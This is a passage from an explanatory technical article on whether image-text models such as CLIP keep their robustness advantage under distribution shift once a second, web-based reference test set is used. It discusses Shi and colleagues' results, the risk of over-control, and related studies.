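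Some training methods make it hard to say what a model's training distribution is. SLIP adds a second objective to CLIP training, matching altered versions of the same image, so the model sees images that the original dataset does not contain. WiSE-FT averages a CLIP model's weights from before and after further training on ImageNet, and no test set obviously corresponds to the resulting model. Shi and colleagues measured both kinds of model but drew no firm conclusion about their robustness.

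The two reference sets should also be closer to each other than to the shifted test set, since otherwise it makes little sense to treat both as roughly in-distribution for all the models. Shi and colleagues argue that ordinary photographs in ImageNet, YFCC and LAION resemble one another more than they resemble sketches. The condition is plausible for ImageNet-Sketch but doubtful for ImageNet-V2, whose makers repeated ImageNet's procedure. ImageNet models lose 5 to 12 points on LAIONet, which is comparable to the 11 to 14 points that Recht and colleagues' models lost on ImageNet-V2. Shirali and Hardt also found that images within a class vary to a quite similar degree in LAIONet and in the version of ImageNet-V2 with the least agreement among annotators. A reference set made from LAION may therefore be about as unfamiliar to an ImageNet model as ImageNet-V2 is. Shi and colleagues acknowledge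 that they have not studied how the distance between the references affects the results.

Finally, a plane through several groups of models is meaningful only if each group follows its own accuracy trend. Noisy training labels can reverse that trend. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows this with coloured digits whose colour is partly correlated with the correct answer. With little label noise, models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy, but with a lot of noise they have lower OOD accuracy. Noisy labels also reverse the trend on satellite images, unless training stops before the model has memorised the noise.

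In other cases a trend exists but is curved. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the probit scale makes the relation between the two accuracies linear, except for datasets with spurious correlations, where an incidental feature tends to accompany a class. Shi and colleagues suggest using their method only when the fit is good enough, but they don't specify a threshold.

### Rankings of models trained on the same data

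When all the models trained on one dataset and the reference set matches it, single-ID effective robustness has no obvious fault, so a new measure might be expected to keep its rankings. Shi and colleagues ranked the models in each group by both measures and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. To compute this statistic, the number of model pairs that the two rankings order differently is subtracted from the number they order the same way, and the difference is divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly reversed ones.

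The agreement ranges from nearly perfect to worse than chance. In the LAION comparison, τ is 0.97 for the ImageNet models on ObjectNet but −0.49 for the LAION models on ImageNet-V2. The 14 LAION models form 91 pairs, so a τ of −0.49 means the two measures rank 68 of them in opposite orders. For YFCC models, τ is 0.85 on ImageNet-R but 0.03 on ImageNet-V2, about what two unrelated rankings would give. For the ImageNet models, τ is always positive, but it falls as low as 0.15 when the second reference set is CIFAR-10.

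Near-ties probably explain part of this. On ImageNet-V2, the multi-ID values of the LAION models have a standard deviation of only 0.57 points, so small errors can easily reorder them. This explanation works less well for ImageNet-Sketch, where τ for the LAION models is −0.27 and the standard deviation is about 2 points. The added reference set, which is not in-distribution for any model in the group, may also bring in differences that have little to do with robustness. Shi and colleagues recommend looking at both measures, not just theirs, when all the models share one training set.

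## How much of the image-text models' advantage remains with two reference sets

Most of the advantage disappears in Shi and colleagues' experiments. With ImageNet as the only reference set, effective robustness averages 2.59 percentage points for models trained on YFCC-15M and 5.96 for models trained on LAION-15M. With two reference sets, the averages are 0.77 and 0.00. In the comparison without image-text models, the average for ImageNet classifiers on shifted test sets that resemble CIFAR-10 similarly falls from 2.58 to 0.04 points.

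| Comparison | Group | Models | One reference set | Two reference sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 21 | −1.43 ± 0.53 | −0.76 ± 0.63 |
| | ImageNet | 89 | 2.58 ± 1.32 | 0.04 ± 0.67 |
| | Mixed data | 38 | −0.24 ± 1.58 | 0.28 ± 1.04 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | 36 | −1.57 ± 1.20 | 0.07 ± 1.68 |
| | YFCC | 13 | 2.59 ± 2.43 | 0.77 ± 0.85 |
| | Mixed data | 54 | 0.73 ± 1.96 | −0.03 ± 1.06 |
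| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | 37 | −5.05 ± 2.21 | −0.02 ± 1.53 |
| | LAION | 14 | 5.96 ± 4.96 | 0.00 ± 0.52 |
| | Mixed data | 56 | 3.32 ± 4.63 | 0.16 ± 0.65 |

The first comparison uses CIFAR-10 as the single reference set, and its averages cover three shifted test sets. The other two use ImageNet, and their averages cover four. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across the models in the group, not a margin of error for the average.

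### Reading the averages

The one-reference figures look small next to the gains in earlier papers, partly because the baseline is different. Fang and colleagues measured how far a model lies above a line fitted only to ImageNet-trained models, which puts those models at about zero. Shi and colleagues fitted their line to the pooled models, so it passes between the groups. In the LAION comparison, this puts the ImageNet models at −5.05 points, about 11 points below the LAION models. With two reference sets, that gap falls to 0.02 points. The gap between the YFCC and ImageNet models falls from 4.16 to 0.70 points, about a sixth of its original size.

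In the CIFAR comparison, the ImageNet models average 0.04 but the CIFAR-10 models stay at −0.76, so the agreement is slightly worse than the 0.04 alone suggests. The gap between them falls from 4.01 points with one reference set to 0.80 with two. On CIFAR-10.1, another newly collected counterpart of CIFAR-10, more than half of the gap remains, falling from 2.73 points to 1.53.

The LAION average of 5.96 points with one reference set also depends on which models Shi and colleagues chose to train. On ImageNet-R, the standard deviation of the 14 models is 8.84 points, almost as large as their average of 9.48. Many of these models are weak by design, since they were trained on small subsets, and the same gain in logits adds fewer percentage points to a weak model. For example, if image-text models always lay 1.5 logits above the line, a model with a predicted accuracy of 3% would reach 12%, a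 gain of 9 points, while a model with a predicted accuracy of 15% would reach 44%, a gain of 29 points. A collection with more strong models would probably have a higher average, so 5.96 points is not a good estimate of the typical gain from training on LAION.

### Fit on each shifted test set

The second reference set improves the fit in every comparison, but by very different amounts.

| Comparison | Shifted test set | Mean absolute error, one reference | Mean absolute error, two references | R², one reference | R², two references |
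|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | CIFAR-10.1 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| | CIFAR-10.2 | 2.22 | 0.95 | 0.981 | 0.996 |
| | CINIC-10 | 2.41 | 1.49 | 0.978 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet-V2 | 1.44 | 0.54 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| | ImageNet-R | 2.55 | 1.30 | 0.879 | 0.965 |
| | ImageNet-Sketch | 1.56 | 1.31 | 0.928 | 0.945 |
| | ObjectNet | 2.60 | 1.98 | 0.903 | 0.936 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet-V2 | 1.33 | 0.51 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
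| | ImageNet-R | 9.23 | 1.32 | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| | ImageNet-Sketch | 7.90 | 2.10 | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| | ObjectNet | 2.88 | 2.38 | 0.849 | 0.906 |

The LAION comparison on ImageNet-R shows the largest change. Across its 107 models, ImageNet accuracy explains only about a fifth of the variation in accuracy on artistic renditions, while ImageNet and LAION accuracy together explain 98%. Little of this increase comes from merely adding a variable, since a column of random numbers would raise the R² of 0.216 by less than 0.01 on average. ImageNet-Sketch shows nearly the same pattern, with R² rising from 0.281 to 0.937. LAION accuracy therefore contains much more information than ImageNet accuracy about how well a model handles drawings.

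ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch also account for most of the 11-point gap. With one reference set, LAION models are 18.9 points above ImageNet models on ImageNet-R and 16.3 points above on ImageNet-Sketch, but only 6.1 points above on ObjectNet and 2.6 on ImageNet-V2. The gaps for YFCC models range from 2.9 to 6.2 points.

Errors on different test sets can cancel to give an average of zero, so each test set needs a separate look. In the next table, "web models" are the 13 YFCC models or the 14 LAION models.

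| Web data and shifted test set | Web models, one reference | ImageNet models, one reference | Web models, two references | ImageNet models, two references | Mixed-data models, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC, ImageNet-V2 | 1.69 ± 1.84 | −1.23 ± 0.46 | −0.16 ± 0.57 | −0.19 ± 0.50 | 0.13 ± 0.79 |
| YFCC, ImageNet-R | 3.44 ± 3.25 | −2.80 ± 1.34 | 1.07 ± 1.17 | −0.41 ± 1.83 | 0.16 ± 1.76 |
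| YFCC, ImageNet-Sketch | 1.90 ± 2.25 | −1.25 ± 1.90 | 0.89 ± 1.29 | 0.14 ± 2.57 | 0.21 ± 1.52 |
| YFCC, ObjectNet | 3.32 ± 2.55 | −0.99 ± 4.23 | 1.27 ± 0.85 | 0.74 ± 4.14 | −0.60 ± 1.01 |
| LAION, ImageNet-V2 | 1.42 ± 1.73 | −1.21 ± 0.56 | −0.03 ± 0.57 | 0.05 ± 0.65 | 0.07 ± 0.61 |
| LAION, ImageNet-R | 9.48 ± 8.84 | −9.45 ± 2.79 | −0.65 ± 1.05 | −0.54 ± 1.90 | 0.56 ± 1.32 |
| LAION, ImageNet-Sketch | 8.71 ± 7.15 | −7.63 ± 3.40 | −1.10 ± 1.98 | −0.72 ± 3.03 | 1.04 ± 2.46 |
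| LAION, ObjectNet | 4.24 ± 2.39 | −1.90 ± 4.48 | 1.77 ± 1.20 | 1.14 ± 4.18 | −1.01 ± 1.44 |

The LAION average of zero combines +1.77 on ObjectNet with −1.10 on ImageNet-Sketch and −0.65 on ImageNet-R. The +1.77 most likely reflects a curved true surface rather than a small real advantage, since the ImageNet models are also above the plane on ObjectNet, at +1.14, while the mixed-data models are below it, at −1.01. On ImageNet-Sketch, the signs are reversed, with the LAION and ImageNet models below the plane and the mixed-data models above it. On both test sets, the LAION and ImageNet models differ by well under a point.

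A remaining advantage is slightly more plausible for the YFCC models. They remain 1.5 points above ImageNet models on ImageNet-R, and their averages are positive on three of the four shifted sets. Shi and colleagues describe all these models as having similar effective robustness, which is fair given the spread within each group but does not mean the YFCC advantage is exactly zero.

The second reference set also does little to reduce the differences among ImageNet models. On ObjectNet, the standard deviation of their effective robustness is above 4 points with either baseline. Two ImageNet models can therefore differ from each other far more than the average ImageNet model differs from the average image-text model.

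### Image-text models left out of the fit

Models not used in the fit provide a stricter test. Shi and colleagues evaluated downloadable models from OpenCLIP, an open-source implementation of CLIP; models from the team that developed SLIP; and CLIP models they had trained themselves and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. In each cell below, the number before the arrow is effective robustness with ImageNet as the only reference set, and the number after it is the value with two reference sets.

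| Model | Web data | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | YFCC-15M | 3.95 → −0.33 | 8.98 → 3.12 | 5.32 → 2.49 | 5.68 → −0.22 | 5.98 → 1.26 |
| OpenCLIP | LAION-400M | 4.70 → 0.38 | 39.80 → 7.49 | 38.92 → −1.31 | 6.94 → −1.35 | 22.59 → 1.30 |
| CLIP from the SLIP team | YFCC-15M | 4.95 → −0.83 | 6.54 → −1.86 | 0.58 → −4.16 | 9.32 → 1.49 | 5.35 → −1.34 |
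| SLIP | YFCC-15M | 5.25 → −0.12 | 14.47 → 5.75 | 7.71 → 2.11 | 14.79 → 5.02 | 10.56 → 3.19 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | YFCC-15M | 0.16 → 0.77 | −2.90 → −1.82 | 2.20 → 3.16 | −3.42 → −3.11 | −0.99 → −0.25 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | LAION-15M | −0.12 → 0.51 | −4.45 → 2.27 | 3.47 → 7.50 | −4.07 → −2.26 | −1.29 → 2.01 |
| WiSE-FT | YFCC-15M | 1.97 → 1.05 | 3.64 → 1.76 | 5.47 → 4.41 | 2.12 → −0.68 | 3.30 → 1.63 |
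| WiSE-FT | LAION-15M | 1.72 → 0.81 | 13.08 → 7.40 | 16.84 → 10.21 | 1.52 → 0.31 | 8.29 → 4.68 |

The most striking case is OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32, a transformer trained on all of LAION-400M. With one reference set, it appears to have 39.80 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R and 38.92 on ImageNet-Sketch. With two, these fall to 7.49 and −1.31. The average over the four shifted sets is 1.30, which makes the fit look a little better than it is because the negative values offset part of the large positive one. The mean absolute error is 2.63 points, down from 22.59. On three of the four sets, the plane predicts this model's accuracy to within 1.4 points.

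Figures from *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) suggest that Shi and colleagues' pooled line does not exaggerate the original gain, even though it fits ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch badly. *Interpreting CLIP* uses a line fitted only to ImageNet-trained models, with a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49 on the logit scale. Its LAION-400M ViT-B/32 scores 60% on ImageNet, for which the line predicts an average of 23.5% under shift. The model actually averages 48%, about 24.5 points more. That average includes ImageNet-A, which Shi and colleagues leave out, so the two papers' figures are not strictly comparable, but the model shows a very large gain over both baselines when ImageNet is the only reference.

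The ViT-B/32 result probably describes a single training run. With one reference set, its standard deviations on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are only 0.00 to 0.03 points. ITRA's documentation page *Load Pretrained Multi-modal Weights* lists two LAION-400M versions of this model in OpenCLIP, whose labels suggest they come from the 31st and 32nd passes through the data. If Shi and colleagues used these two, the small spread shows only that the model changed little in its last pass.

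### SLIP and fine-tuned models

SLIP, which adds a second training objective to CLIP, keeps an average of 3.19 points with two reference sets, more than any other model trained only on image-text data in these tests. The ordinary CLIP models from the same team average −1.34. SLIP's lead over them is 5.2 points with one reference set and 4.5 with two, so it depends little on the choice of reference. One would expect this if both kinds of model learned from the same photographs and the second objective produced the lead. However, the SLIP models vary a good deal, with a standard deviation of 4.77 points on ImageNet-R, and the altered images used in their training make their training distribution uncertain.

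Ordinary fine-tuning continues a CLIP model's training on ImageNet, here for 50,000 steps. For LAION models, average effective robustness after fine-tuning rises from −1.29 to 2.01 when the second reference set is added. Their lead over ImageNet models still shrinks, as in the general pattern, from 3.8 points with one reference set to 2.0 with two. Much of the rise in their average comes from the pooled line used with one reference set, which also puts ImageNet models at −5.05. The average with two sets combines very different results, from +7.50 on ImageNet-Sketch to −2.26 on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-Sketch, the plane has a larger mean absolute error for these models than the single line, 7.50 points compared with 4.78.

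For WiSE-FT, Shi and colleagues averaged the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights equally. LAION models fine-tuned this way have the largest remaining advantage in the table, averaging 4.68 points. The advantage is 7.40 points on ImageNet-R and 10.21 on ImageNet-Sketch, but less than a point on ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2. It is therefore mainly on drawings and other renditions, where LAION models already had the largest apparent gains.

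Scale is a less likely explanation for the WiSE-FT result than for the OpenCLIP result on ImageNet-R, because the WiSE-FT starting models were Shi and colleagues' own CLIP models, trained on at most 15 million pairs. But a fine-tuned or averaged model may still have a combination of ImageNet and LAION accuracy unlike that of any model used to fit the plane, in which case no data support the plane's prediction for it.

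### Extrapolation and test images seen in training

The image-text models used to fit the plane are ResNet-50s and ResNet-101s trained on at most 15 million web images, some with ImageNet images mixed in. The only transformers in the fit were trained on ImageNet alone. OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 differs from the fitted image-text models in architecture, and its training set is about 27 times the size of their largest. It is also far more accurate, with a zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of 60% when trained on LAION-400M, against 32% and 34% for ResNets trained on YFCC-15M, as Crabbé and colleagues report.

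Small errors in the plane's slope grow over such a distance. If a model's LAION accuracy lies 1.5 logits beyond the range of the fitted models and the plane's weight on that accuracy is wrong by 0.1, the prediction is off by 0.15 logits, or almost 4 points when accuracy is near 50%. A remainder of 1.3 points is therefore no evidence of an advantage in a model like this. Even the 7.49 points on ImageNet-R could come from an error of about 0.2 in the weight. An error of this size in the opposite direction could also hide a real advantage of several points.

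Shi and colleagues do not discuss a further problem with the downloaded models. They held out the YFCC and LAION test images from their own training runs, but they took these images from YFCC-15M and a sample of LAION-400M, the collections on which other teams had already trained the downloaded models. Those models have presumably seen most of the test images, with their captions, during training. If this raises their accuracy on the second reference set, the plane predicts too high an OOD accuracy and their effective robustness comes out too low. With a weight of 0.5 on that reference, an increase of 0.2 logits would lower their effective robustness by about 2.5 points near 50% accuracy.

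The size of the effect is unknown. It is unlikely to explain most of the fall from 38.92 to −1.31 on ImageNet-Sketch, because the models in the fit show the same kind of fall without this problem. It could matter for the small negative averages, such as −1.34 for the SLIP team's CLIP models. The fine-tuned models do not have this problem, since Shi and colleagues trained them from the start.

### Raw accuracy and newer models

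None of these adjustments changes how many shifted images a model classifies correctly. In Crabbé and colleagues' results, a ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet's labels scores 75% on ImageNet and 35% on average under shift, while the same architecture trained on LAION-400M scores 60% and 48%. Someone who needs to classify unusual pictures would still choose the LAION model. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares a large collection of models, 14 of the 15 models with the highest OOD accuracy are vision-language models. The best of them reaches 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the best self-supervised model trained on a large dataset. *Beyond Accuracy* attributes the lead partly to factors "likely linked to the language part of the models". Its ranking doesn't adjust OOD accuracy for ordinary accuracy, so the vision-language models could lead it and still have an effective robustness near zero.

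Newer image-text models still show large gains when ImageNet is the only reference. Crabbé and colleagues include models trained on LAION-2B and on DataComp, a more recent collection of web images and texts. Their DataComp ViT-L/14 scores 79% on ImageNet and 76% under shift, about 38 points above what their ImageNet-only line predicts. They analyse only shifts from ImageNet, where most zero-shot CLIP models are clearly more robust than fine-tuned or supervised ones. They explain this choice by citing Shi and colleagues' finding that no model stands out once YFCC is also a reference.

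No one appears to have published a two-reference comparison for models trained on DataComp or DFN data, or for MetaCLIP or SigLIP 2. All the two-reference values therefore come from one study, by Shi and colleagues, presented at NeurIPS in 2023. A replication would have to repeat the whole procedure on the newer data, with image-text models strong enough that the plane no longer has to extrapolate from ResNets with one-third accuracy on ImageNet to transformers with three-quarters or more.

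## Whether the second reference set removes an error or the effect itself

The near-zero averages Shi and colleagues found have two possible explanations. Image-text models may never have had an advantage, in which case the comparison at equal ImageNet accuracy was unfair and the second reference set corrects it. Alternatively, training on web data may make models better at classifying shifted images while also raising their accuracy on test images from the same web data. Holding that accuracy fixed would then remove the gain the comparison was meant to measure.

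Statisticians call this kind of mistake over-control. Suppose a trial of a blood-pressure drug compares only patients with the same blood pressure after treatment. The trial will show little effect on strokes, because the drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure.

Shi and colleagues call the influence of training data on a one-reference evaluation a confounder, which their method removes. But training data affects a model's accuracy on the web reference set, just as a drug affects blood pressure measured after treatment. Training data also affects ImageNet accuracy, which effective robustness has always controlled for, so anyone who objects to controlling for any consequence of training would also have to reject effective robustness. The narrower objection is that accuracy on the second reference set may partly reflect skill with the shifted images, as well as the general ability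 that effective robustness is supposed to discount.

### How a plane can hide a real gain

The following algebra comes from the definitions and is not a published result. Let x and y again be the accuracies on the two reference sets. Suppose that group A follows logit(y) = logit(x) − c and group B follows logit(y) = logit(x) + c, with c greater than zero. Define

z = (logit(y) − logit(x) + c) / 2c.

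Then z is 0 for every model in group A and 1 for every model in group B, so the two reference accuracies together reveal which data a model was trained on. Now give group B a real gain of g logits on the shifted test set:

logit(OOD) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b + g · z.

Substituting the definition of z gives

logit(OOD) = (w₁ − g/2c) · logit(x) + (w₂ + g/2c) · logit(y) + b + g/2.

This is still a plane. Least squares will find it and leave every residual at zero, whatever the size of g.

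In the earlier example with models A and B, c was 0.847, both weights were 0.5 and the intercept was −0.5. If group B also has a real gain of 0.847 logits, model B's accuracy on the shifted set rises from 48.1% to 68.4%, while model A stays at 48.1%. The fitted plane becomes logit(OOD) = logit(y) − 0.076. It predicts both accuracies exactly, so both models have zero effective robustness even though B is 20 points more accurate on the shifted set.

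The gain has changed the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0 and 1, but a researcher who doesn't know the true weights can't tell. A larger gain would make the weight on x negative, which would at least be suspicious. Shi and colleagues' published tables give the quality of fit and the residuals but not the weights, so readers can't use them to check for this.

Least squares also guarantees part of the result. In logits, the residuals of the fitted models average zero and have no linear relation to logit(x) or logit(y), and therefore none to z. If the fit contains only groups A and B as defined above, the average residual of each group must then be exactly zero, even if individual models lie far from the plane. In that case, we can learn something from the scatter around the plane but not from the group averages.

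In practice, the difference between the two reference accuracies varies within a group, models trained on blends of the two datasets fall between the groups, and effective robustness is measured in percentage points instead of logits. The group averages can therefore differ somewhat from zero, but the fit still tends to shrink any consistent gap between web models and ImageNet models.

### The same problem in a theory of accuracy trends

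Nguyen and colleagues developed a simple theory to explain why blending two datasets gives intermediate robustness. It has two classes and a linear classifier, and each source of images has a direction in which the classes differ. As the number of training examples and the number of dimensions grow together, accuracy approaches

probit(accuracy) = k · ρ · cos(θ).

Here θ is the angle between the directions of the training data and the test data, and ρ measures how clearly the classes separate in the test set. The factor k depends on the amount and quality of the training data and on the training algorithm. More data or a better algorithm raises k on every test set, which moves a model along a straight line. Training data from a different source changes the angles, and therefore the slope of the line. Training on a blend of two sources gives a direction between theirs, and Nguyen and colleagues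 prove that the slope also lies between theirs.

Their theorem also implies a result they do not state: if each source has a matching reference set, effective robustness with those two sets is zero for every model trained on source A, source B or a blend. This holds however closely one of the sources resembles the shifted images. Each model's direction combines the directions of A and B, so on the probit scale its accuracy on any third test set is an exact weighted sum of its two reference accuracies, with the same weights for every model.

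Suppose the cosine between the directions of the two sources is 0.6, and k and ρ are 1 throughout. Each model then scores 84.1% on its own reference set and 72.6% on the other. The table compares two possible shifted sets, with the one-reference baseline fitted to models trained on source A.

| Cosine between the shifted set and each source | Model A, shifted accuracy | Model B, shifted accuracy | B's effective robustness, one reference | B's effective robustness, two references |
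|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 for A, 0.64 for B | 73.9% | 73.9% | +8.9 | 0 |
| 0.56 for A, 0.72 for B | 71.2% | 76.4% | +13.3 | 0 |

In the first row, both sources prepare a model equally well for the shifted set, and the 8.9-point gain comes entirely from the mismatched reference. In the second row, source B is better preparation, and model B is 5.2 points more accurate than an equally well-trained model A. The one-reference measure overstates this benefit, and the two-reference measure does not show it.

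The theory assumes linear models with two classes, which real image classifiers are not, and the residuals that Shi and colleagues report are small but not zero. But the theory predicts residuals near zero whether or not web data help with the shifted images, so small residuals cannot by themselves rule out a real benefit.

### What blends and held-out models can add

Blends can reveal some of the gains that a plane fitted only to the two pure groups would hide. Suppose a blend has a z of 0.3 but shows the full gain of 0.847 logits, because a small amount of web data is enough to learn the relevant skill. That plane would predict only 30% of the gain, so the blend's actual accuracy would be 0.593 logits above the prediction, or about 14 points near 50% accuracy.

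However, a gain that grows in proportion to z leaves no such trace. Such a gain is realistic because Nguyen and colleagues found that, when two sources are blended, the accuracy trend moves smoothly from one source's trend to the other's as the proportions change.

On ImageNet-Sketch, models trained on blends of ImageNet and LAION lie above the plane, while models trained on either dataset alone lie below it. An early gain from web data could explain this, but the pattern reverses on ObjectNet, which makes simple curvature at least as plausible.

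Testing on held-out models has a similar limitation. OpenCLIP's model trained on all of LAION-400M is a good test of whether the plane extends to larger models, but it comes from the same source as the LAION models used in the fit and has presumably learned the same kinds of skill. If the plane hides a real gain in the smaller models, it could hide one in the larger model too.

A more useful held-out model would have high accuracy on the web reference set without being specially prepared for the shifted images, such as a model trained on web photographs but no drawings. If its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell well below the plane, that would be evidence that the plane's predictions already included a benefit of training on drawings.

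The regression could instead give each training source its own constant and estimate the weights from differences among models trained on the same source. The difference between the constants would then estimate the real gain. This works only if some models with the same training data have different combinations of x and y. If logit(y) − logit(x) is the same for all of them, z and the source constants carry identical information, and the regression cannot separate them. Close accuracy trends make this worse because they leave little variation within a group.

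The two-reference measure can still detect gains that don't come from the choice of data source, such as SLIP's lead over ordinary CLIP models trained on the same photographs.

### Drawings in the LAION reference set

The risk of over-control is greatest for LAION. Shi and colleagues selected its test images by their text and describe no filter for style, so a drawing of a dog would qualify if its text named exactly one ImageNet class. If the test set contains such images, accuracy on it partly measures the same skill as accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

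Suppose a fifth of the LAION test images are drawings. A web model that correctly classifies 60% of the photographs and 60% of the drawings scores 60% overall. An ImageNet model that correctly classifies 30% of the drawings needs 67.5% on the photographs to reach the same score. Matching the two on LAION accuracy therefore pairs the web model with an ImageNet model that is better at photographs. The web model's skill with drawings then adds little to its measured effective robustness, because that skill has already raised its reference accuracy. The real share of drawings in the LAION test set is unknown.

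The changes in fit are consistent with this concern. Adding LAION accuracy improves the fit most on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the two shifted sets made up of drawings and other renditions, and much less on ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2, which contain photographs. But ImageNet accuracy already predicted the results on the photographs well, so the fit there had less room to improve.

Removing the drawings from the LAION test set would only partly help. The test set would no longer measure skill with drawings directly, but LAION models would probably still do better than ImageNet models on the remaining web photographs. The two reference accuracies would then still distinguish the models trained on LAION, and the accuracy predicted by a fitted plane could still include the benefit of having seen drawings in training.

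*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) provides independent evidence that the content of the training data matters for these two test sets. In its experiments, the effective robustness of CLIP models on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch depends on which split of the data they were trained on, but it barely changes across splits on the ImageNet shifts that the paper classes as natural rather than stylistic. Similarly, on DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles, the choice of split strongly affects every domain except real photographs.

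The case that the second reference set removes an error is stronger for ImageNet-V2. The six web sources that Nguyen and colleagues compared all produced the same trend on it. If familiarity with pictures like those in ImageNet-V2 gave web models a real advantage, that advantage would probably have varied across such different sources. A different group of models also leads on ImageNet-V2 when the YFCC test set replaces ImageNet as the only reference, as one would expect from a mismatch.

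On ImageNet-V2, the second reference set probably removes mostly an error. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, it probably also removes some of the real benefit of training on LAION, though the available experiments don't show how much. ObjectNet is harder to judge, but results on it differ between web sources, which suggests that some data prepare models better for unusual viewpoints and backgrounds.

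### How the conclusions about training data fit together

Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution determines CLIP's robustness, and Nguyen and colleagues found that different web sources make models robust to different shifts. Shi and colleagues concluded that zero-shot CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers. Ludwig Schmidt is an author of all three papers, and their findings are largely compatible because Shi and colleagues addressed a different question from the other two groups.

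The finding that language contributes little holds under either approach. In one experiment, Fang and colleagues trained a CLIP model on ImageNet pictures with their original Flickr text, starting with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million image-text pairs. Using the pretrained encoder raised accuracy without adding effective robustness.

A model trained on YFCC-15M without a language model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift. A CLIP model with the same transformer architecture, trained on the full captions, scored 37.9% and averaged 19.9%.

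The models compared in each experiment learned from the same images, so a mismatched reference set should affect them about equally. The mismatch therefore cannot easily explain why language made so little difference.

Fang and colleagues also ruled out two other features of CLIP as causes of its effective robustness. They tried different captions and class names in over a hundred experiments with a trained CLIP model. Some choices increased effective robustness, but only by substantially reducing accuracy. Mixing the model's predictions with random guesses has the same effect, because random guesses are no worse on shifted images than on familiar ones. Several contrastive training methods applied to ImageNet pictures alone produced little or no effective robustness.

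The dispute is about comparisons between data sources. With ImageNet as the reference, Fang and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues ask how much accuracy on the shifted set changes when web data replace ImageNet data and ImageNet accuracy stays the same. Their answer includes every effect of the new data, from general skill with web photographs to experience with sketches. Shi and colleagues ask how much of that change remains when the models also have the same accuracy on a web test set. If the two reference accuracies capture everything about the data that matters for the shifted set, the training data can have a large effect in the first comparison and none in the second.

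This is close to the distinction between a total effect and an effect beyond ID accuracy, but one-reference effective robustness is not quite the total effect. It compares models at equal ImageNet accuracy, which favours models trained on other data. In the second row of the numerical case above, changing the source at the same k raises shifted accuracy by 5.2 points, whereas one-reference effective robustness is 13.3 points. In the first row, the total effect is zero, yet one-reference effective robustness is still positive. The results of Fang and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues are therefore good evidence that data sources lead to different trends, but they probably overstate how much a model gains from training on data other than ImageNet.

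Which question matters depends on the purpose. Someone assembling a training set needs to know how accurate the model will be on the images it will be used on. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each candidate source on several shifted sets and taking more images from the better sources. For this purpose, their advice is sensible whether or not accuracy on a web test set could have predicted the benefit.

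Even they did not rely on effective robustness alone. LAION and Conceptual Captions had similar effective robustness on all four shifted sets, but when training sets were small, accuracy improved with more data at slightly different rates for the two.

Researchers testing whether a new training method makes models less sensitive to distribution shifts have a better reason to use two reference sets. With ImageNet alone, the method could look successful merely because its inventors applied it to web data. Taori and colleagues, however, treated larger and more varied training data as an intervention too, so on their view a benefit that comes from the data still counts. The two-reference measure is better suited to finding benefits that the choice of data does not explain.

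### Image-text and self-supervised models with large datasets

*Beyond Accuracy* offers a different argument that image-text models have a real advantage. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, do worse even when their datasets are similarly large, so the amount of training data cannot be the only reason for the advantage. The top image-text score is 0.87, from SigLIP 2 trained on the WebLI dataset, and the top self-supervised score is 0.79, from a version of DINOv2 trained on the LVD-142M dataset.

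The comparison is weak evidence about language unless the datasets also have similar content, which it does not ensure. All five of its shifted test sets involve changes of style: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, and three sets of images with altered textures, only edges or only silhouettes. A dataset with many drawings and graphics would prepare a model for these better than an equally large dataset of photographs. *Beyond Accuracy* acknowledges that training on similar kinds of images is "certainly a factor" in the robustness of image-text models, but its ranking does not separate this factor from language.

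The ranking shows how much the choice of training data matters among image-text models. Four of the top 15 are CLIP-type models with the same architecture, ViT-L/14. Their OOD scores are 0.80 with LAION-2B, 0.83 with DataComp, 0.84 with DFN-2B and 0.85 with MetaCLIP's 400 million pairs. The MetaCLIP model scores highest although its dataset is only about a fifth the size of LAION-2B. The 5-point range among the four is more than half of SigLIP 2's lead over DINOv2, and the LAION-2B model is only one point ahead of DINOv2.

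The models also differ in their exposure to ImageNet. The DINOv2 model uses a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels, whereas the image-text models classify from class names. Judging by the similar layer that Radford and colleagues trained on CLIP's features, this difference may not matter much for the raw scores, but it would matter for effective robustness.

The YFCC experiment by Fang and colleagues is a better test of whether language helps, because it matches the source of the images as well as their number. The CLIP model led by only 1.1 points under shift, and it also led by 2.2 points on ImageNet. But the experiment used 15 million images, and its models were less than 40% accurate on ImageNet, so it cannot rule out a benefit of language that appears only at a much larger scale.

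## Keeping ImageNet as the reference but measuring something other than accuracy

*LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) keeps ImageNet as the only reference set but predicts OOD accuracy from how far a model's wrong answers are from the right ones, rather than from ImageNet accuracy. (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, who proposed the two-reference baseline that adds a web test set, are a different team.) With this predictor, image-text models and ImageNet models fall close to a single line on four of five shifted test sets.

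### How severe a mistake is

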